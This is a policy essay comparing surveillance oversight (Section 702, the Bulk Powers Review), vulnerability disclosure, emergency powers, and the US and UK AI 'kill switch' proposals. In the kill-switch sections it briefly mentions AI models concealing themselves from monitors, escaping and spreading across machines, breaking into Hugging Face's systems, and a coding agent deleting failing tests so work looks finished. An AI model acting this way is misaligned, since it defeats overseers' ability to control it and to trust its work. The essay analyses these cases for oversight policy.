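Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each target. It has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Agencies cannot target Americans, but they also obtain Americans' messages to and from targets, and can search for those messages later.

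PCLOB judged the Section 702 programme much more useful than the phone records programme. Its separate 2014 report described about 30 cases in which Section 702 first led the agencies to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it helped an existing investigation. The programme collected the emails that exposed Zazi. The contrast is informative because the same board examined both programmes in the same year and was able to recognise a useful one.

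The board also concluded unanimously in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for political repression, because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. That was a reasonable judgement about collection, but much of the trouble came from how officials searched the collected data. The FBI has acknowledged improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In 2023 the board warned of "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", as quoted in Tuccille's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026).

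Congress tightened the rules for searches in 2024. PCLOB's staff concluded in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that the changes were working and that the programme made the country safer. The staff relied on several figures, each of which leaves something out.

| Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing used Section 702 information in 2025 | Whether other sources could have supplied the information |
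| The NSA followed the rules for choosing targets at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024 | Any harm from collection that followed the rules |
| FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025 | Searches that nobody recorded |
| 98.5% of FBI searches for Americans followed the rules from April to November 2024 | Searches that nobody audited, and any harm from permitted ones |
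| FBI searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025 | The reasons for the searches |

In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned of an FBI tool that let agents filter search results to show particular people's messages. The FBI had not counted or audited the tool's use. The Brennan Center for Justice argues that the number of searches for Americans in 2024 is therefore unknown, and that nobody can take the reported compliance rate at face value. PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter mostly showed messages that the agent's broader search had already found. But an agent who has found 10,000 messages cannot read them all, and the filter makes it easy to pick out one American's.

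Critics and defenders also disagree about how to interpret the number of searches. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) treats the fall since 2023 as a sign of much better compliance. Nextgov reports that recorded searches rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025, though part of that increase could be due to agents starting to record searches they had previously made with the filter.

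The staff also worried that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might deter agents from proper searches and lead them to miss a threat. That would be a side effect of a safeguard, and it deserves to be measured too. The fall in searches does not show that this happened, since searches would also fall if most of the earlier ones had been unnecessary.

In a statement on the staff report, Senator Ron Wyden drew attention to the rise in sensitive searches, which the FBI declined to explain (Wyden, 2026). He also objected that the report omitted a secret interpretation of Section 702 that the board had covered in a classified annex in 2023. Readers without a security clearance cannot tell how important the omission is.

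### Section 702 and the board in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension. Surveillance continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of it in March, and the law allows collection until that approval runs out in March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that companies would not refuse to comply. Because collection continued, the lapse shows almost nothing about how the country would manage without the programme.

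The court's March ruling is secret, but the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approval and record-keeping, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and two senators complained in late October that it had done neither. The Justice Department's inspector general had found the FBI largely compliant in 2025 but could not conclude that its problems were entirely over.

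Renewal of FISA Section 702 now depends on a dispute over whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes an effort to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would be more likely to demand changes, takes over. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include the extension, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reported that Senate leaders were still negotiating the defence bill on 3 December.

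PCLOB cannot settle the argument because it lacks a quorum. It needs three members, and President Trump removed its three Democrats in 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Staff therefore produced the 2026 report, and no quorate board has voted on it. Civil liberties groups told Nextgov that it was neither independent nor the product of a real board. Its figures may still be accurate, and many come from other agencies' audits. But in 2014 readers could see where members of different parties agreed and disagreed, which the 2026 report does not show.

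According to the Cato Institute (2026), a federal district court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered reinstatement, but the government appealed, and the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute. In November, James (2026) was still urging the court to protect the board, warning in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies.

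### Britain's Bulk Powers Review

Anderson's Bulk Powers Review of 2016 reached a much more favourable conclusion about collecting data in bulk. It covered the British intelligence agencies' powers to intercept communications, obtain records of communications, hack into equipment and hold large sets of personal data. Anderson worked with a technical expert, an experienced investigator and another barrister. They studied about 60 cases and the agencies' internal assessments of the powers.

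Like PCLOB, the team asked whether another method could have done the same job. It found that the alternatives were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive. For example, an agency that can't analyse a suspect's communications might have to send in an informer, who would risk injury and learn a lot about the suspect's family and friends. Anderson concluded that there was a proven operational case for three of the powers and a distinct but unproven one for bulk hacking.

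One of the powers closely resembled the American phone records programme, which PCLOB had just found to be of little value. The findings may have differed partly because the agencies used the two powers at different rates. The NSA had searched its records starting from about 300 phone numbers, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications for communications data in 2015 alone. The British agencies also kept the records for 12 months, compared with five years in the American programme. Frequent use gives reviewers many more chances to find a case in which a power mattered, though it doesn't prove that the power is valuable.

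Anderson's favourable finding needs more support than PCLOB's unfavourable one, because agencies that help select the cases will tend to offer their successes. The internal documents provide some of that support, since officials had not written them to persuade a reviewer. Anderson's terms of reference covered only whether the powers were useful. It was for Parliament to decide whether they were worth the loss of privacy, so it would be wrong to cite the review as having answered that question.

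### A hacking tool that escaped

Governments also hold hacking tools, which can do harm if stolen. The NSA discovered a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited it to break into them. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years while officials debated whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. They told the company only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

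In May, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. Europol counted 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The National Audit Office estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated worldwide losses of up to $4 billion.

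NotPetya followed in June. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and destroyed their data. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018. The drug company Merck alone lost about $870 million.

Only part of this damage was a side effect of the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret. Victims of both attacks had not installed a fix that was already available, and NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and a second leaked NSA tool. But if Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, far fewer computers would still have had it in 2017. Even if the secrecy accounted for only a tenth of the estimated $14 billion, the side effect would be $1.4 billion, most of it borne by people with no connection to the NSA's targets. Former NSA employees told the Post that EternalBlue had produced exceptional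 intelligence, but the public cannot weigh that benefit against the damage.

### Deciding whether to keep a software flaw

The US government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, a few months after NotPetya. An "equity" here means an agency's interest in either using a flaw or having somebody fix it. The process applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known:

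1. The agency that has the flaw submits a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, they try to settle the matter with the submitting agency.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if it can't reach one.
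5. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten agencies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The charter lists four groups of questions for them to consider. The first covers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users will install a fix. The second covers how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work and whether there is another way to get the same information. The third and fourth cover how exposure of the government's secret knowledge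 of the flaw would affect its relations with companies and with other countries.

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the government discloses software flaws or keeps them secret, covers side effects better than most procedures for security measures because agencies that represent businesses and the public have a vote. Critics object to who runs it and what it exempts. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, recommended in 2016 that Homeland Security run the secretariat instead of the NSA, which has an interest in keeping flaws secret, but the 2017 charter left it with the NSA. The charter also exempts some flaws obtained under agreements with foreign partners or private sellers, so an agency can avoid the process by buying a flaw on condition of secrecy.

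The public learns very little about the results. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it kept secret. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether it discloses nearly all flaws or only those it no longer needs.

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it, and AI changes how likely that is. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of flaws that year and put the rate at 15% to 20%.

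| Yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw | Chance that it is still secret after five years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 75% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% (invented, for widespread AI searching) | 3% |

Models such as Mythos 5 can search for flaws faster than human experts, so the rates from 2017 are probably too low now. This strengthens the case for disclosure, and reviewing a secret flaw once a year may no longer be enough. Ten agencies can discuss 39 flaws a year one at a time, but if AI finds several thousand, they would need general rules, such as automatic disclosure of any flaw in hospital or power-grid software, and could discuss only the difficult cases individually. Manufacturers would face a similar backlog, and attackers can use a published flaw until users install the fix.

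### Testing an AI monitoring programme

If a government scanned chatbot conversations for attempts to make a pathogen and sent alerts to investigators, reviewers could apply PCLOB's 2014 test to every success the agency claimed. They would ask whether the developer's own safety staff would have found the same plotter, or whether a warrant for one suspect's account would have been enough. If other methods would nearly always have worked, the programme would add little to the risk reduction that Mueller and Stewart call R, however many successes it had contributed to.

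Reviewers need a random sample of cases to judge a programme's harm, as well as the agency's best cases to judge its benefit. If the programme produces 10,000 alerts a year, reviewers could draw 300 at random and find out what happened to the people involved. This would give a good estimate of how many innocent people investigators had questioned, but it could easily miss rare successes. Even if none of the 300 alerts had exposed a real plot, as many as 100 of the 10,000 might have.

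If real plotters are so rare that neither method finds one, reviewers could have specialists hold test conversations that resemble a plot and count how many the software misses. Anyone who uses Brand's argument for a programme without successes would have to show that the programme passes such a test.

Reviewers need to measure harm to privacy separately from compliance, because officials could follow every rule and still do a great deal of harm if the rules let them read a million conversations a year. Reviewers could count the people whose conversations officials read and the people who lost a job or an account after a false alert, and record how long the agency kept the conversations. The count of conversations read would have to cover every way of reaching them, including filters. Reviewers could also compare the agency's logs with developers' records of what they had handed over.

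Much of this evidence would have to stay secret, so the public would have to rely on the reviewers. It therefore matters whether the president can dismiss them. A legislature could require the agency to publish totals and the reviewers to publish any disagreements among themselves, neither of which would help a plotter much.

Finally, reviewers should ask what would happen if the programme's contents leaked. An agency that tests AI models will collect working jailbreaks, and a thief could use them much as WannaCry's makers used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit. Unlike a stolen conversation, a stolen jailbreak becomes far less useful once the developer blocks it. The agency could therefore be required to report each jailbreak to the developer within a fixed number of days, and to get outside approval to keep it secret for longer.

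## Emergency powers: how long they last and what limits them

Even if reviewers find that a power does more harm than good, the harm continues until somebody ends or narrows the power. Posner and Vermeule, who want judges to defer to the government in emergencies, see no evidence in American history that each crisis leaves people with permanently less liberty. Later studies comparing emergencies in many countries are less reassuring.

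### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a government bypass some of the usual checks on it. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. The increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would decline in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would decline in a year under emergency rule.

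The state of emergency may not have caused the decline in democracy. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also weaken democracy directly, for example by making voters more willing to support a strongman. Or a leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as part of the plan. Researchers can adjust for the severity of a crisis, at least roughly, but they can't measure a leader's intentions. Even if leaders' plans explain much of the result, emergency powers are still dangerous because they make such plans easier to carry out.

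*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) examines the emergency powers that constitutions allow. Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, but these differ in how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared what happened after natural disasters. Governments don't cause these disasters to gain power, so the comparison partly avoids the problem of separating cause from effect.

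More people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages, although Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected stronger powers to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. A weak civil service could also explain the deaths, because a country with one might both write sweeping emergency powers into its constitution and build unsafe houses. The result is still a reason not to assume that stronger powers give better protection.

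Neither study gives a good estimate of the risk from an AI shutdown law, because a state of emergency can affect policing, the press and public meetings all at once, while a shutdown order goes to one company. This difference in scope will narrow if people come to rely on a few models for news and most of their office work.

### Endings in France, Michigan and Pennsylvania

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and officials could confine people to their homes. Within weeks, officials had put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest around the time of the Paris climate summit, although the emergency had been declared in response to terrorism. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

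By then, parliament had put milder versions of several emergency measures into an ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, but the permitted area had to be at least as large as the suspect's town, and a judge had to approve home searches. These measures were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. Expiry dates on both the emergency and the law that followed did not prevent milder versions of the emergency powers from becoming permanent through normal votes in parliament.

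Limiting one emergency power achieves little if officials can use another for the same purpose, as happened in Michigan during the COVID-19 pandemic. The state's legislature declined to extend the governor's emergency powers beyond April 2020, but the governor continued to use emergency powers under a 1945 law that set no time limit. The state's supreme court struck that law down in October 2020. Within days, the health department reissued many of the restrictions under a separate public health law.

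Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could renew an emergency declaration every 90 days, and legislators who wanted to end one needed a two-thirds majority to override a veto. Voters then changed the constitution so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless a majority of the legislature votes to extend it. An emergency over opioid overdoses, which the governor had been renewing since 2018, lapsed in August 2021 because legislators did not extend it.

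The reforms in these two states are evidence against a general ratchet, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the reforms came only after governors had used their emergency powers, which made them needlessly partisan. It wants legislators to set the rules for AI emergencies before anyone is tempted to abuse the powers.

### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

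The published text of the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a draft from ten days before the bill was introduced. It covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at U.S. cloud prices, and earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the revenue condition at first exempts new models, which officials know least about, because they earned nothing the year before. The bill requires the secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, so the secretary could close this gap. The secretary could also use this power to extend the law to smaller companies without a vote in Congress.

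Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Under the bill, covered incidents include 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

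Only the trigger based on deaths and damage has a minimum severity, so an ordinary fault could count as loss of control. For example, a coding agent that deletes a customer's failing tests to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. But the bill also requires that an incident has already happened. If officials learned that a model would probably escape tomorrow, they could not act under the bill today unless the model had already hidden something from its monitors.

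After an incident, the secretary can order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which could mean stopping the model entirely, cutting off its users, or suspending particular accounts. Courts applying a proportionality test would also consider whether a milder measure could work and how badly the order would hurt people. The bill mentions disruption to critical infrastructure and switching users to a backup system only as matters for the secretary to consider when writing rules about which controls companies must maintain. It doesn't explicitly require the secretary, when issuing an order, to consider the effects on those who depend on the model, such as a hospital.

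Suspending a few accounts would do much less harm than a full shutdown. But the secretary may identify which accounts to suspend, and one permitted reason is a risk that the user will break the company's terms of service. After any covered incident, a dishonest official could use this provision to cut off a journalist or a rival.

| Time since the order | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its records, and tells users how the order might affect them |
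| 48 hours | Deadline for the company to ask the secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| 7 days at most | The secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days | Deadline for the company to go to the federal appeals court in Washington |
| No limit set | The end of the order, the court's ruling, and the secretary's report to Congress |

Users have no right to advance warning, so a business may learn of the order when its software stops. Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure, so Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued over the June 2026 directive, could not have used it. A company that asked for reconsideration at the last moment could wait a week for an answer, and the secretary could refuse the request by not responding.

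Defying an emergency order can cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would almost certainly obey even an order it considered unlawful. Officials face no penalty for a mistaken order. As in June, a company that is unsure how much to switch off has a strong incentive to switch off more than necessary.

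### The British clauses

Sobel's amendment in the House of Commons and a later one in the House of Lords, with largely the same wording, would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that computer systems covered by the regulations are compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. Such a risk has a "reasonable likelihood" of causing, for example, large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

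Unlike most triggers in the American bill, this one has a minimum severity. It also lets ministers act before anyone dies and covers attacks in which a person directs the AI. But a likelihood is harder to verify than a death toll, and the minister who wants to use the power also judges whether the condition is met.

In ControlAI's copy of the Commons amendment, data-centre operators would have to install the means to obey an order, rehearse doing so regularly, and complete a review after a shutdown before resuming operations. The Lords version, in the August list of amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), extends these duties to AI providers and adds a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaking them. The review is meant to prevent a repeat, but after a false activation it would prolong an unnecessary outage.

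Ministers would have to report each shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The clauses set no expiry date and do not themselves require notice to customers or a proportionate response, although human rights law would still apply. Regulations could also give ministers enforcement powers against an operator suspected of breaking its duties, including the power to take "any other action necessary to control the risk", wording that hardly limits what they can do.

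Both versions mention a right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel a requirement or award compensation. In the Commons version, this right applies to the enforcement powers, not to the original shutdown order. The Lords version seems to contain a numbering mistake, because it grants the right when ministers use powers under the subsection that sets the prison terms. An operator could probably still seek ordinary judicial review of the order itself, but courts rarely award damages in such reviews.

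The British government has proposed a different power in the same bill. Under amendments that UK Parliament published on 4 September, ministers could bar an organisation that runs or supplies an essential service from using a particular vendor's products. Those products could include an AI model. Ministers would have to consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate, and would normally have to consult both the organisation and the vendor. The order would apply only to named organisations, which limits the outage. But ministers could withhold their reasons and forbid the recipient from revealing that the order exists, so a patient whose hospital lost a system might never learn why.

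### Progress in Congress and Parliament

On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it, but by then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in a Democratic majority.

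A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could then act before an incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not allow, but they would have to rely on a prediction.

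Sobel's clause had the support of 11 other MPs from several parties, but the bill went to the Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones and two other peers then tabled their own version, and the Lords discussed the issue on 1 September. The government rejected a shutdown power ten days later. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, and that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including ways to learn from near misses. A week later, the government proposed its own narrower amendment on AI incidents.

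### Sponsors and critics

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and they cite the incident as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical.

The bill probably would not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left it, but the bill also requires that the company offer the system to others, and an unreleased model would not meet that condition.

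The sponsors' other example is the June 2026 directive. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the government as having to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models. This example supports the bill better than the Hugging Face incident does, because it shows what officials do without a law made for the purpose. A written procedure with a timetable for appeals would be an improvement, even with the faults described above. However, the bill doesn't stop officials from using export controls again if they find its conditions inconvenient, much as Michigan's health department turned to another law.

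The British supporters also say the present law leaves a gap. Clement-Jones told the Lords that security services and regulators have no quick statutory way to compel a shutdown, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The government's reply is right about a model that runs abroad, but it is weaker for a model that criminals are running in a British data centre. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, gives this as one of his cases in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

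Cato's essay is about state governors, not the federal bill, but its main complaint applies to both. Many state laws define a disaster so broadly that any "man-made" event threatening life or property qualifies. A declaration lets the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato wants an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts that AI disrupted the power grid. Under that standard, public anxiety or a company's internal warning would not be enough on its own.

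The critics in Reason object to the power itself. Thierer calls it "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, particularly because AI models are a communications technology and the US Constitution protects speech. Congress considered emergency control over the internet in 2010, but the effort failed, partly because of fears for free speech and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause forbidding orders motivated by a model's political output. Adding one would not hinder the response to a real emergency.

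Thierer also expects the law to put American developers at a disadvantage, since it does not bind Chinese ones. The direct burden would fall on only a few very large companies, for which a shutdown mechanism is probably a small expense. Losing foreign customers could be a larger burden. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes fears of an American switch for cloud services and cites a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents worried about having access to services cut off. Proton sells European alternatives to those services, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but an American law with no protection for foreign customers would give them another reason to leave.

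### Comparing the safeguards

A safeguard that delays the first order can give a threat time to grow. If an escaped model doubles the number of machines it occupies every hour, a three-hour wait lets it spread from 100 machines to 800. Several useful safeguards avoid this delay because they apply only after the order is issued.

| Safeguard | Side effect it mainly limits | Delay before the first order | AI Kill Switch Act | British Lords clause |
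|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | False activation, use on a pretext | From minutes to days, while officials gather evidence | One of four triggers has a numerical threshold | Severe risk required, but the minister judges it |
| Narrow scope | Loss of service for bystanders | Little if the controls already exist | Order must suit the incident | Allows a choice between one AI system and a whole data centre |
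| Expiry date | Long outages, lasting pressure on companies | None | No | No |
| Independent review | Uncorrected mistakes, misuse | None if it follows the order; hours or more if it comes first | Appeals court, with no deadline for a ruling | High Court in some cases; report to Parliament |
| Compensation | Financial losses | None | No | High Court may award it in some cases |

India narrowed its grounds for declaring an emergency after its government abused them. The constitution had allowed an emergency for "internal disturbance", which Indira Gandhi's government used from 1975 to 1977 to jail opponents and censor the press. A 1978 amendment replaced the phrase with "armed rebellion". An AI law could similarly replace "a goal that is not intended" with a list of observable events, such as a model running on machines its developer has not authorised. Officials with access to logs can check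 for that within minutes, whereas counting $100 million of damage may take weeks. Cato suggests that the experts who confirm the event should be independent of the company involved. They should also be independent of the agency, which may want support for a decision it has already made.

Limiting the scope of an emergency order does the most to protect bystanders, and how much this delays the order depends on preparation. Sorting hospitals from other customers during an attack might take a day. If the developer maintains a list of hospitals and tests it every few months, officials can keep them connected from the first shutdown order. However, this exemption would leave a gap in the shutdown, and an attacker might use a hospital's account.

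An expiry date limits the cost of a mistaken order even if nobody admits the mistake. If a mistaken shutdown cost $1 billion a day, an order that lapsed after three days would cost at most $3 billion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a week could pass before the secretary answered the company, which would cost $7 billion. A suspension as long as Anthropic's, 19 days, would cost $19 billion. But automatic expiry could also let a hostile model come back because a legislature failed to meet in time. To reduce that risk, a judge could grant the first extension, and legislators would have to vote for anything longer. Cato would give governors about 14 days before legislators must approve a declaration, which is reasonable for a flood but long for an outage that affects a whole economy.

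The official who gave the order also has to be unable to extend it alone. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Pennsylvania's rule works better because the governor can't renew a declaration alone.

American surveillance law offers a model for independent review that doesn't slow the first response. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could require officials to show a judge their evidence within 24 hours of ordering a shutdown. This would deal with honest mistakes fairly well, but it would protect less against misuse if only the government could present evidence. The company, and ideally someone representing its customers,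 should therefore be able to reply.

Compensation is the safeguard most likely to be missing when people need it. In 1952, the US Supreme Court denied it to oil companies whose Manila depots the army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Customers of a suspended AI model could expect little unless a statute promised them payment. That promise would not add a legal step before a suspension order. Officials worried about the cost might hesitate to issue one, but paying from a central fund instead of the agency's budget would reduce that worry. The fund could pay customers for each day without service and exclude the developer if its own negligence had caused the incident.
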